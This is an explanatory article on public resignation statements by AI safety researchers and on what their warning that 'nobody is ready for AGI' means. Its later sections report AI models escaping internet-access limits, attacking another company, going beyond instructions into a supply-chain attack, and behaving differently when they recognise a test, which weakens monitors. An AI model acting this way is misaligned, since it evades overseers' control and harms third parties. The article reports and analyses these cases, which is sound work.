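# "Nobody is ready for AGI" in the exit statements of AI safety researchers

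## The statements and the people who made them

Since 2024, several researchers have resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and publicly warned that nobody is prepared for the AI these companies are trying to build. The best-known is Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness until October 2024. In his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. This claim can be shortened to "nobody is ready for AGI", but the people who have made it, or something close to it, were often talking about different things.

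AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or outperforms people at most work. OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work. There is no agreed test for when a system qualifies, and Brundage called AGI "an overloaded phrase" because it suggests a sharp line where he saw a gradual rise in ability. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some writers set the bar higher. Fortune (2024), in an August report on departures from OpenAI, used the term for systems that would outdo all humans combined. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for the history because the people who left in 2024 wrote mainly about AGI, while those who left in the autumn of 2026 wrote more often about superintelligence.

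A frontier lab is a company, such as the three named above, that trains the most capable AI models. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety includes alignment and also covers preventing deliberate misuse and theft of the model. An exit statement is a public post, letter, essay or leaked farewell message in which someone explains why they are leaving a lab.

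### Three teams at OpenAI

Much of the early history runs through three OpenAI teams that no longer exist.

OpenAI set up the first, Superalignment, in July 2023 to find out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. According to Fortune (2024), the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it then had and hoped for a solution within four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) also cited a Bloomberg report of 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year after setting it up, and would fold its work into broader research. The team apparently never received most of the promised computing power. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, put its actual share at around 1 to 2 percent.

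AGI Readiness, Brundage's team, worked on policy. Brundage divided its subject into two questions: whether OpenAI could responsibly handle increasingly powerful AI, and whether the rest of the world could manage it, partly by regulating OpenAI. The teams he led over the years started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before release, and drove the first several of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness in October 2024, when Brundage left. Its economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage announced the breakup in the same tweet as his resignation, and Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated it as the day's buried news.

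Josh Achiam, who was then building the third team, Mission Alignment, was to take over some of the projects. The team was meant to keep all of OpenAI's work in line with the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI dissolved this team too, in February 2026. The date is less well documented than the other two. The evidence for it is a blog, Future Humanism (2026), which mentioned the team on 13 February in a round-up of that week's departures from AI safety work.

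OpenAI reassigned the staff of AGI Readiness when it dissolved the team, and they could have continued the same work in other departments, so the dissolution alone does not prove neglect. But within about sixteen months OpenAI had also dissolved Achiam's team, which had taken over projects from Brundage. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had led a team called Policy Frontiers, listed the end of AGI Readiness and Brundage's departure among her reasons for leaving.

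### Which statements count

An exit statement counts as a readiness warning only if its writer says that someone, whether a single company, the industry, governments or humanity at large, is unprepared for AI more capable than today's. The writer need not use the word "ready". The ten statements below are the prominent cases that meet this rule, and there are probably others.

| Date of statement | Writer | Employer | Job | Whom the writer called unprepared |
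|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | OpenAI and the world |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment, co-lead of Superalignment | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | OpenAI, every other frontier lab and the world |
| November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Policy researcher, former lead of Policy Frontiers | OpenAI |
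| January 2025 (left November 2024) | Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | Every lab |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | Humanity in general |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Pretraining researcher | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| September 2026 (left July 2026) | Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety and alignment | AI developers in general |
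| September 2026 (left about three weeks earlier) | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | AGI safety researcher | AI developers in general |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | OpenAI and other AI companies |

The last column involves some judgement. Brundage named each of his targets. Campbell was less direct, though Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* linked her exit to worries about OpenAI's readiness for human-level AI. According to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026), Chughtai argued that AI capability is growing faster than the understanding of how to align it, and Engels argued that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe enough to build its own successors. Neither man singled out Google DeepMind.

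Sharma only just belongs in this group. His letter became famous for the words "the world is in peril", which appear in the title of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’* (2026), but people can be in peril even when they are prepared. He is included because he also wrote that human wisdom must grow as fast as the human capacity to affect the world, which is a very general claim about preparation. He gave no specific reason for leaving and accused no company of being unready.

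Zoë Hitzig's statement does not count as a readiness warning, though it is a borderline case. She resigned from OpenAI in the same week as Sharma's letter, after two years as a researcher there, and gave her reasons in a guest essay in the New York Times. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* presented her alongside the researchers who build safety guardrails, and most of the coverage that week ran the two resignations together. Her essay, however, expressed "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and about the chatbot's potential for manipulating its users. AI already on sale could cause the harm she described, because a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to exploit what people tell its product. A company could also drop all its advertising and still be unprepared for AGI. The case is borderline because a more capable chatbot would presumably be better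 at manipulation, so her worry grows with the technology. But she did not make that argument herself, and the rule goes by what the writer claimed.

The same test excludes many of the departures that the press has called an exodus. Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years and whom Fortune (2024) covered alongside Brundage, objected to the company's use of copyrighted material. Fortune's report of that August named eight other researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, but a resignation alone doesn't show what a person thought of the company's preparations. The most striking omission is Sutskever, who led the team charged with preparing for superintelligence and left within days of Leike. In his farewell he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, which was nearly the opposite of what Leike said about readiness.

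### Who was speaking, and how

The first five statements all came from OpenAI, within ten months, but four of the five new statements in 2026 came from people leaving Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This makes it harder to attribute the warnings to trouble at OpenAI, which was a reasonable explanation in early 2025. OpenAI had briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023 and had then lost both leaders of Superalignment, and Fortune (2025) described Adler's exit as the latest in a run of internal disputes. Four people are not many, and they may have encouraged one another, since Coxon, Engels and Chughtai all went public within a week. Still, Altman's management alone cannot account for their warnings. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, in the same sentence.

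The writers also knew different things. Leike, Chughtai and Engels did technical research on alignment or safety. Brundage, Campbell and Kokotajlo worked on policy and governance. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had therefore seen how the company checks its models under deadline.

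Coxon is the exception among the ten because his job was to make models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text. He said so in his opening post, which Harici (2026) reproduced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) described his position correctly, but other coverage did not. Leong (2026), for example, called him a safety researcher in the headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. The mistake misrepresents his expertise, since a pretraining researcher is well placed to judge how quickly models are improving but has no special insight into the safeguards that other teams are building.

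The form of each statement affects how much readers can infer from it. Kokotajlo wrote an email to his team. Campbell posted her message on OpenAI's internal Slack and later published it on her Substack, so her first readers were colleagues who knew the background. Brundage wrote a long set of questions and answers, which gave him room to say what he did not mean. Robinson wrote an essay for The Atlantic. Leike, Adler, Coxon, Engels and Chughtai used X, where many more people see the first post of a thread than the rest. Coxon's consisted of five short sentences. When a writer in that format says a company is acting irresponsibly, it can be hard to tell whether the complaint is about its present conduct, its plans or its chances of being prepared later.

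### Four readings

On the narrowest reading, "nobody is ready" is a complaint that one employer's managers have cut corners. Better managers could fix that, or a researcher could find a more careful company. Leike's move to Anthropic, where he went on to co-lead the Alignment Science team, fits this reading.

The claim may instead be about every lab. If no company knows how to align a system much more capable than today's, a researcher achieves little by moving from one to another. After working at two of the leading labs, Coxon quit the industry altogether (Hajdari, 2026). Engels turned down offers from both OpenAI and Anthropic before joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

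A third possibility is that the world's governments, laws and institutions are unready. This could be true even if every lab were faultless, because a company cannot write its own regulation or decide how a country should deal with mass automation. The world could also be ready while the labs were in a poor state, if governments were able to stop them in time.

These three readings describe the present, while the fourth predicts that preparations will still be unfinished when the AI in question arrives. Being unready today does not settle that, because the outcome also depends on how fast AI develops and how fast people prepare. Brundage called being on track "a different question" from being ready. He thought the answer would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard safety turns out to be, though he already considered the remaining gaps substantial.

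## What Miles Brundage meant by "ready"

Brundage published his farewell post on 23 October 2024, two days before he left OpenAI. In it, he asked himself how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness. His short answer was that no frontier lab was ready and that "the world is also not ready". He explained what he meant in the next three paragraphs.

Brundage began by playing down the news, saying he did not think the verdict was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". This is only his account of what his superiors believed. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson that praised his plan to do independent research and said the company was "excited to learn from his work", but did not address whether its leaders shared his view. If he was right about them, the people in charge of getting OpenAI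 ready already agreed that the work was unfinished.

He then left open whether anyone was on track to be ready "at the relevant time". He described recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

Finally, he defined "ready for AGI" as readiness to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" in a safe, secure and beneficial way. This definition treats AGI as a rising scale of ability rather than a single milestone, and it lists what people must be able to do. But it still relies on the word "readiness", so it doesn't specify how good the preparations have to be.

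### Who, for what, to do what, and when

Military planners have had the same trouble with the word. Rumbaugh (2017), in *Defining Readiness*, told the US Congress that people were using "readiness" in different senses, which made it hard to settle whether the armed forces faced a readiness crisis. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* gives the Korean War example of Task Force Smith, an American unit stationed in Japan that was ready to deploy to Korea but not capable of combat. People could correctly have called the unit either ready or unready, depending on what they meant.

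The political scientist Richard Betts dealt with this by asking three questions: readiness for what, of what, and by when? John Harvey, a retired admiral, applied them to the US Navy in War on the Rocks' *Get Real on Military Readiness* and complained that people in Washington too often treat readiness as a yes-or-no question. With AI it helps to split "for what" in two, because a lab might be able to build a system safely but not release it safely. A claim about readiness for AI then has four parts to fill in: who is ready, for what level of AI, to do what, and when.

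| Blank | Brundage on the labs | Brundage on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Who is unready? | OpenAI and every other frontier lab | "The world", including the governments that would regulate the labs |
| For what level of AI? | "Increasingly capable" systems, with no level named | The same |
| To do what? | Develop and deploy AI safely, securely and beneficially | Govern AI safely, securely and beneficially |
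| When? | October 2024 | October 2024 |

The division of tasks between the labs and the world follows from the two kinds of readiness Brundage's team worked on, OpenAI's and the world's. Brundage did not state the division explicitly.

He was specific about which labs had to be ready but vague about who else did. He wrote in the same post that good outcomes depend on decisions in governments, non-profits, civil society and industry, but he did not say which of these had to be ready, or whether one well-prepared country would be enough. His largest omission was how capable the AI would be. A slightly better chatbot and a system that runs a company are both "increasingly capable", and a lab could be ready for the first while being far from ready for the second.

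Brundage used the present tense, so he meant that preparations would not suffice if the AI in question existed in October 2024. In Betts's sense, as War on the Rocks explains it, a country is ready if it can turn its potential strength into actual strength between deciding to do so and the start of the war. A country with a small army could therefore be ready today if it could count on enough warning. Brundage would presumably have described that country as on track rather than ready. A reader who applies the military meaning to his sentence will misread the "when" and find a forecast that he deliberately left out.

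Two months later, Brundage gave more detail in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, a response to OpenAI's announcement of o3, a model that was unusually good at mathematics and programming. He thought that within a few years companies would almost certainly build and deploy AI that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. He wrote that companies needed to improve their safety culture and processes dramatically by the end of 2025 at the latest, and he listed demands for governments. He thought AI developers were much less likely to run out of ideas, chips or energy than everyone was "to run out of time to prepare". He was more definite and more alarmed here than in his farewell post, and he was writing after seeing new evidence, so this post is not a reliable guide to what he had in mind in October.

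### A scale instead of a threshold

The missing level was partly a matter of principle, given Brundage's dislike of "AGI" as a sharp line. He mentioned in the post that his team had been fleshing out a framework of "levels of AI". He was apparently referring to a scale that OpenAI had shared with its staff that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), it had five levels:

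1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

Goldman (2024) pointed out at the time, in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, that none of the five levels is called AGI.

On a scale like this, a company's readiness has to be judged separately for each level. The labs' safety policies are meant to keep the risks of state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level, but a company could follow its policy with its current model and still have no idea how to handle a model two levels higher. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including the start-up Magic, which called its document an "AGI Readiness Policy".

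Later events suggest that Brundage was right to avoid a threshold. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on a yes-or-no question with no agreed test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026. A few months earlier, the commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. If Brundage had warned only about the day AGI arrives, his readers would now be arguing over whether that day had passed. But his wording is vaguer, so there is no point at which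 anyone could check whether he was right.

### Preparing for something new

People can be unready for a technology that does not exist yet, even if nobody knows exactly what it will require, just as they can be unready for a pandemic that has not started. Brundage also brought up pandemics, but to make a different point. He had once told effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, that forecasting AI progress was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many sensible policies do not depend on the date. He changed his mind when he concluded that most policymakers act only if a problem seems urgent. His example was COVID-19, which followed many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

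Governments could prepare for COVID-19 before the virus appeared, because many of the things that help against one new virus also help against another. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, was meant to measure those general capacities. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* lists its six categories, which include preventing biological threats, detecting them early and responding quickly. *Learning from the past*, a survey of spine surgeons, reports that the index, which covered 195 countries, put the United States among the "most prepared".

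The pandemic began within months, and at first the scores seemed worse than useless. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared them with deaths per person in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores now tended to have fewer deaths. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue against rejecting the indices too easily. They point out that most of the critical studies relied on simple measures, such as total cases and deaths up to a fixed date, and Goldschmidt's results show how much the choice of date can matter.

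So people can prepare for a threat they have never faced, but it is very hard to show beforehand that they have prepared enough. Showing that a country is unready for a new disease takes only one essential gap, such as having no way to test for the virus, while showing that it is ready would take a complete list of everything the response will require. Brundage made the first kind of claim, which requires much less knowledge of the future. But it still requires knowing which gaps are essential, and the early death figures suggest that even specialists can be wrong about that.

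The comparison is imperfect because the index's designers could draw on earlier outbreaks, while AGI has no precedent. But if AI improves gradually, as Brundage believed, each model gives its developers some practice for the next. OpenAI relies on this when it releases systems step by step and corrects problems that appear in use. Practice helps only if the next system fails in similar ways. The Strategy Bridge notes, for example, that the American force sent to Iraq in the early 2000s was ill prepared for the counterinsurgency it had to fight and needed to change its doctrine and training quickly.

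### Is the verdict trivially true?

A critic could reply that Brundage's definition is so broad that nobody could ever meet it. Its three adverbs and three verbs combine into nine tasks, from developing AI securely to governing it beneficially, and failing at any one of them counts as being unready. There will also always be a more capable system to prepare for. If so, Brundage was only saying that the world is imperfect, and OpenAI's leaders could agree with him because agreeing committed them to nothing. The word has been stretched this way in the military debate, where a second article in War on the Rocks describes a use of "readiness" so broad that it includes recreation programmes for the troops.

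The point about ever more capable systems is easier to answer, because Brundage thought it made sense to ask whether OpenAI was on track to be ready, and that question would be pointless if readiness were impossible. He must have had a limited range of systems in mind, though he did not specify it. Once the level of capability is fixed, the verdict can turn out to be false. By October 2024 OpenAI had been running ChatGPT for almost two years, with outside testing and published safety reports that Brundage's teams had helped establish, so one could reasonably argue that it was ready for the first level of its own scale.

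Outsiders can also judge labs against a demanding standard without giving them all the same grade. A review panel graded six AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), about seven weeks after Brundage's post. The overall grades ranged from a C for Anthropic to an F for Meta. On their strategies for avoiding existential disaster, Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D−, while the other three companies failed. The panel considered all six companies' strategies inadequate for keeping human-level AI safe and under control. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not neutral. But a company with a convincing plan could have passed, so "nobody is ready" was a finding here and not true by definition.

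The point about the nine tasks is harder to answer. Brundage had told OpenAI's executives and board what he thought the gaps were, but he did not publish the list. Readers therefore know that he found at least one important failing, but not which. The possible failings vary widely. In the same post he worried that people were not prepared "politically, culturally, or otherwise" for a world in which few of them need to work. A lab could make its models impossible to steal and perfectly obedient without doing anything about that. The word "beneficially" is the weakest part of the definition, because he did not indicate how much benefit, or for whom, would be enough. His verdict is informative, but much less so than its bluntness suggests, and anyone who wants to act on it has to find out separately what is missing.

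### An unusual protest

Most of the post does not read like a protest at all. Brundage gave three overlapping reasons for leaving and said he could not easily rank them:

- He had no time for research he considered important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped to write OpenAI's own.
- He wanted to be less biased, and to have others see him as less biased, than an employee can be.
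- He had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI, including telling its leaders about the gaps.

Brundage did not list OpenAI's lack of readiness among his three reasons for leaving. On whether people should work at OpenAI, he wrote "in many/most cases, yes", and he especially recommended its work on safety and security. He said OpenAI had offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and would have no right to review his publications in advance. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

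He also thanked 29 people for comments on drafts of the post, including Sam Altman, Steven Adler and, it seems, David Robinson. Adler and Robinson both later published their own warnings. If the draft that Altman saw contained the verdict, he could have objected to the remark that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute it.

Journalists suspected that Brundage had not given all his reasons for leaving. Meyer noted that OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years and had just given his economics team to the new chief economist, and suggested that this might have finally prompted him to go. Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly trying to become a for-profit company at the time, and quoted a social media user who inferred that Brundage had stopped advising OpenAI's leaders because they were not listening. Lovely also offered a possible reason for Brundage to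 keep his criticism mild. A public attack might put pressure on OpenAI, but it would also discourage safety-minded people from working there, which would be a serious loss if they could still influence the company.

Lovely's explanation fits the text best. Brundage argued in the post that a lab's culture matters greatly because regulation leaves many decisions to the people who work there. In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduced, he told them that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission and that they had an obligation to speak up. He also warned them that "we only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes". This doesn't prove that he was holding back. He may simply have meant what he wrote, since he could believe without contradiction that OpenAI was unready, that it was a good place to work on becoming ready, and that he could do more elsewhere.

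His next step supports the reasons he gave. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking. Kahn named no frontier lab among its funders, although some current and former lab employees had donated. By then Brundage was speaking more sharply. He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules" on safety testing, and in *The Launch of AVERI* he argued that they should not judge their own safety work, however dangerous or ordinary AI turns out to be.

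AVERI also wants auditors to assess whole companies as well as individual models, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed in an interview in *Scaling Laws*. A model can pass every test while the company that built it has poor security or ignores its safety staff. According to Kahn, the research paper released with AVERI's launch proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that labs already arrange, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. Under this scheme, an outside auditor could publish the kind of detailed assessment that Brundage had given OpenAI's board in private.

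## When the claim is about one employer

Brundage's verdict covered every frontier lab, so it would have meant the same if he had been leaving Google DeepMind. Several others who left OpenAI wrote mainly about the company they knew, and it can be hard to tell how much of this applies to other labs. One way to find out is to imagine that the writer had left a rival lab at the same time and ask whether the sentence would still be true.

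A complaint that the employer had given the Superalignment team too little computing power clearly fails this test. Nobody leaving Anthropic could have made it, because that team was OpenAI's. The claim that no one knows how to control AI much smarter than people clearly passes, since it would be true whichever company the writer had just left. Many sentences are harder to classify because the answer depends on what was happening inside a rival, which the writer could not see. It is safest to read those as claims about the employer alone, though the rival may have been just as bad.

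A claim that fails the test can still matter to everyone. If OpenAI builds AGI first, its own failings will cause the damage, and its competitors' caution will do little to prevent it.

### Three warnings from 2024

Kokotajlo told his team in an April 2024 email that neither the world nor the company was ready, the New York Times reported that June. His claim about the world easily passes the test because it does not depend on where he worked, but his claim about the company is harder to classify. That August he told Fortune that OpenAI was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". That could include problems no company could handle alone, such as mass unemployment, in which case every rival was unready too. But he was guessing at why other safety researchers had left OpenAI, and a reason for leaving one company is most naturally read as a complaint about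 that company.

Leike's thread on X in May 2024 contains both kinds of claim. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". Safety culture and processes, he wrote, had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for its next generations of models. These complaints are about how OpenAI divided its time and money, since Leike could not see the same decisions as closely at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

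In the same thread, however, he called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done. Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* reports that he found it hard because people urgently needed to work out how to keep control of AI far more intelligent than themselves. That scientific problem would have been just as unsolved if he had been leaving Google DeepMind.

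Leike's move to Anthropic is easiest to understand if he distinguished being unready for AGI from not taking the problem seriously. Anthropic could not control a much smarter system either, or it would not have needed an Alignment Science team, but he presumably expected it to take the problem more seriously. Someone who leaves one lab for another may be objecting only to a lack of seriousness, since a company can prepare seriously and still be unready. Leike also seems to have thought that OpenAI could be repaired. He ended by telling its employees that he believed they could "ship" the necessary cultural change and that he was counting on them.

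Six months later, Campbell gave the mildest of the three warnings. In her parting message, she asked colleagues to consider that "our current approach to safety might not be sufficient" once much stronger AI arrived, which they thought could happen within the decade. She did not say that the approach was already failing or would certainly fail.

Whether her warning passes the test depends on what she meant by "our current approach". If she meant OpenAI's particular procedures, her warning was only about OpenAI. But she may have meant the general method of training a model to behave well, testing it for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards where the tests find problems. Other frontier labs used much the same method in 2024, so her doubt would apply to them as well. Her work gives some support to this broader reading. She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, and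 after leaving she planned to think about the limits of such tests, among other questions.

Her reasons for leaving were much more specific to OpenAI. Besides losing Brundage and their team, she could not see a place there to continue her kind of policy research. Changes at the company over the previous year also unsettled her, as did the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture.

Campbell and Leike worked in different parts of OpenAI, and both thought its culture had got worse, which makes the complaint more credible than if only one of them had made it. But their reports aren't quite independent, because Campbell had probably read Leike's post. He had told employees to act with "the gravitas appropriate" to their work, and she told them to act "with appropriate gravitas".

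### Robinson's argument

Robinson made the fullest case against OpenAI's culture almost two years later, in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. He also wrote that AI companies in general were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters report.

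Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports and had also worked on the rules behind them. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model needs. Reuters says that he helped draft it, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) says that he led the drafting of the current version. On 10 September, less than a month before he announced that he had quit, he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

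Robinson thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or new laws. He argued that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, whereas people who handle dangerous technology need humility. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but objected that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and leaves too little room for care.

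His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. OpenAI releases its systems, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them.
2. A company that works this way is bound to have failures from time to time.
3. The failures get bigger as the models become more capable.
4. A failure could soon be so bad that nobody can undo it.
5. Developers therefore need to get things nearly right the first time, before they build much more capable models.
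6. OpenAI does not work like that, and its culture makes it unlikely to start.

OpenAI would accept the description of its method, which it openly defends. It is also hard to deny that a company which finds faults through failures will keep having failures. The claim that failures grow with capability is less certain, because safeguards might improve just as quickly. As evidence that they had not, Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue in testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In the best-known case, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

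OpenAI then tightened its security, but the controls failed again. 凤凰网 reports that a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, according to 华尔街见闻.

Robinson's argument depends mostly on the claim that a failure could soon be irreversible. Without it, he would have shown only that trial and error leads to damaging failures, which plenty of industries have survived. He supported the claim by quoting Paul Christiano, who had written that the rapid acceleration of AI posed a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation on 9 September 2026 and sits on the committee that has the final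 say over OpenAI's safety decisions.

Robinson was shrewd to cite Christiano, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss a member of its own safety committee. But Christiano was describing a risk, and Robinson's conclusion depends on how large it is. His demand for near-perfection looks modest if the chance of disaster is one in ten, but if it is one in a million, a company could reasonably answer that the benefits of moving faster are worth the risk. Robinson had to show that the chance of disaster, even if small, was large enough to outweigh those benefits.

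If Robinson had worked elsewhere, only what he wrote about OpenAI's method and culture would change. The steps of his argument between those two points apply to any lab that works by trial and error. His essay is therefore a broader warning than its title suggests, though nearly all the evidence he could give from personal experience is about one company.

Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* shows the outlook Robinson was criticising in a friendlier light. Brockman fondly recalled his time at the payments company Stripe, where the team worked for 24 hours without sleep and finished a job that others expected to take nine months. None of them had started out as payments experts. He considered the ability to learn an unfamiliar field from first principles the core skill there, and said it carried over well to OpenAI. He was talking about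 credit cards, so it would be unfair to treat the story as an admission about safety at OpenAI. Still, an engineer who has seen nine months' work done in a day has some reason to distrust experts who insist on going slowly, and Robinson wanted OpenAI to listen to those experts.

### "Other people do"

Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no one employee's mistake could cause a catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

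Robinson thought that some of the necessary skills had existed for decades and that OpenAI had failed to bring them in, whereas "nobody is ready" suggests that nobody has them yet. In three and a half years there, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system to grow without collapsing. If he was right, this part of OpenAI's unreadiness was harder to excuse than a gap in human knowledge, and easier to fix, because the company could hire people with those skills.

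On alignment, though, he agreed with the slogan. He wanted a new science of alignment before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, and no other industry has one that AI companies could adopt. He pointed out that researchers don't even have a complete definition of alignment, and that a model may be able to recognise a test and disguise its behaviour. A nuclear engineer could advise OpenAI on how many separate shutdown methods it needs, but not on whether a model will try to get round them.

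This also limits how much AI companies can borrow from nuclear safety. Backup systems make a reactor safer because a pump and its spare seldom break for the same reason. But a method that gets a model past one monitor may also work on the next, so three layers of protection could fail together. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it is being watched.

华尔街见闻 gives a recent example of the problem with tests. In results dated 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond its instructions in a cybersecurity test and begun a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The model often noted in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it may or may not have behaved better in the real world. Apollo, which also evaluated the model, concluded that good behaviour in its tests could not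 show whether Astra was aligned, partly because the model was so aware of being evaluated.

The comparison with aviation has a different difficulty. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, responded to the essay that AI had made a leap in a few years like aviation's from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. He said aviation suffered heavy losses in learning its safety lessons but had time to learn them, while AI does not. The experts whom Robinson wanted OpenAI to hire therefore owe much of their knowledge to trial and error. AI companies can still use what those experts know about checklists and backups without repeating the crashes. But there are few past accidents to study for dangers peculiar to AI, and Robinson argues that the world may not be able to withstand many.

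### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI explained why it releases systems gradually in a 2025 document, *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the reasoning at length before criticising it. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the best way to prepare was to practise by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release in full because it feared malicious uses.

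OpenAI later came to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, it argued, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". Releasing a model, it said, teaches its developers about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people enjoy the benefits. The company concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

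The point about giving society time is strong, and Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants does not answer it. A lab that kept its systems secret until they were nearly perfect might be better prepared itself, but schools, employers and governments would have to deal with the finished product without any practice. Nuclear engineers face less of this trade-off, because most people can use electricity from a new reactor without changing what they do.

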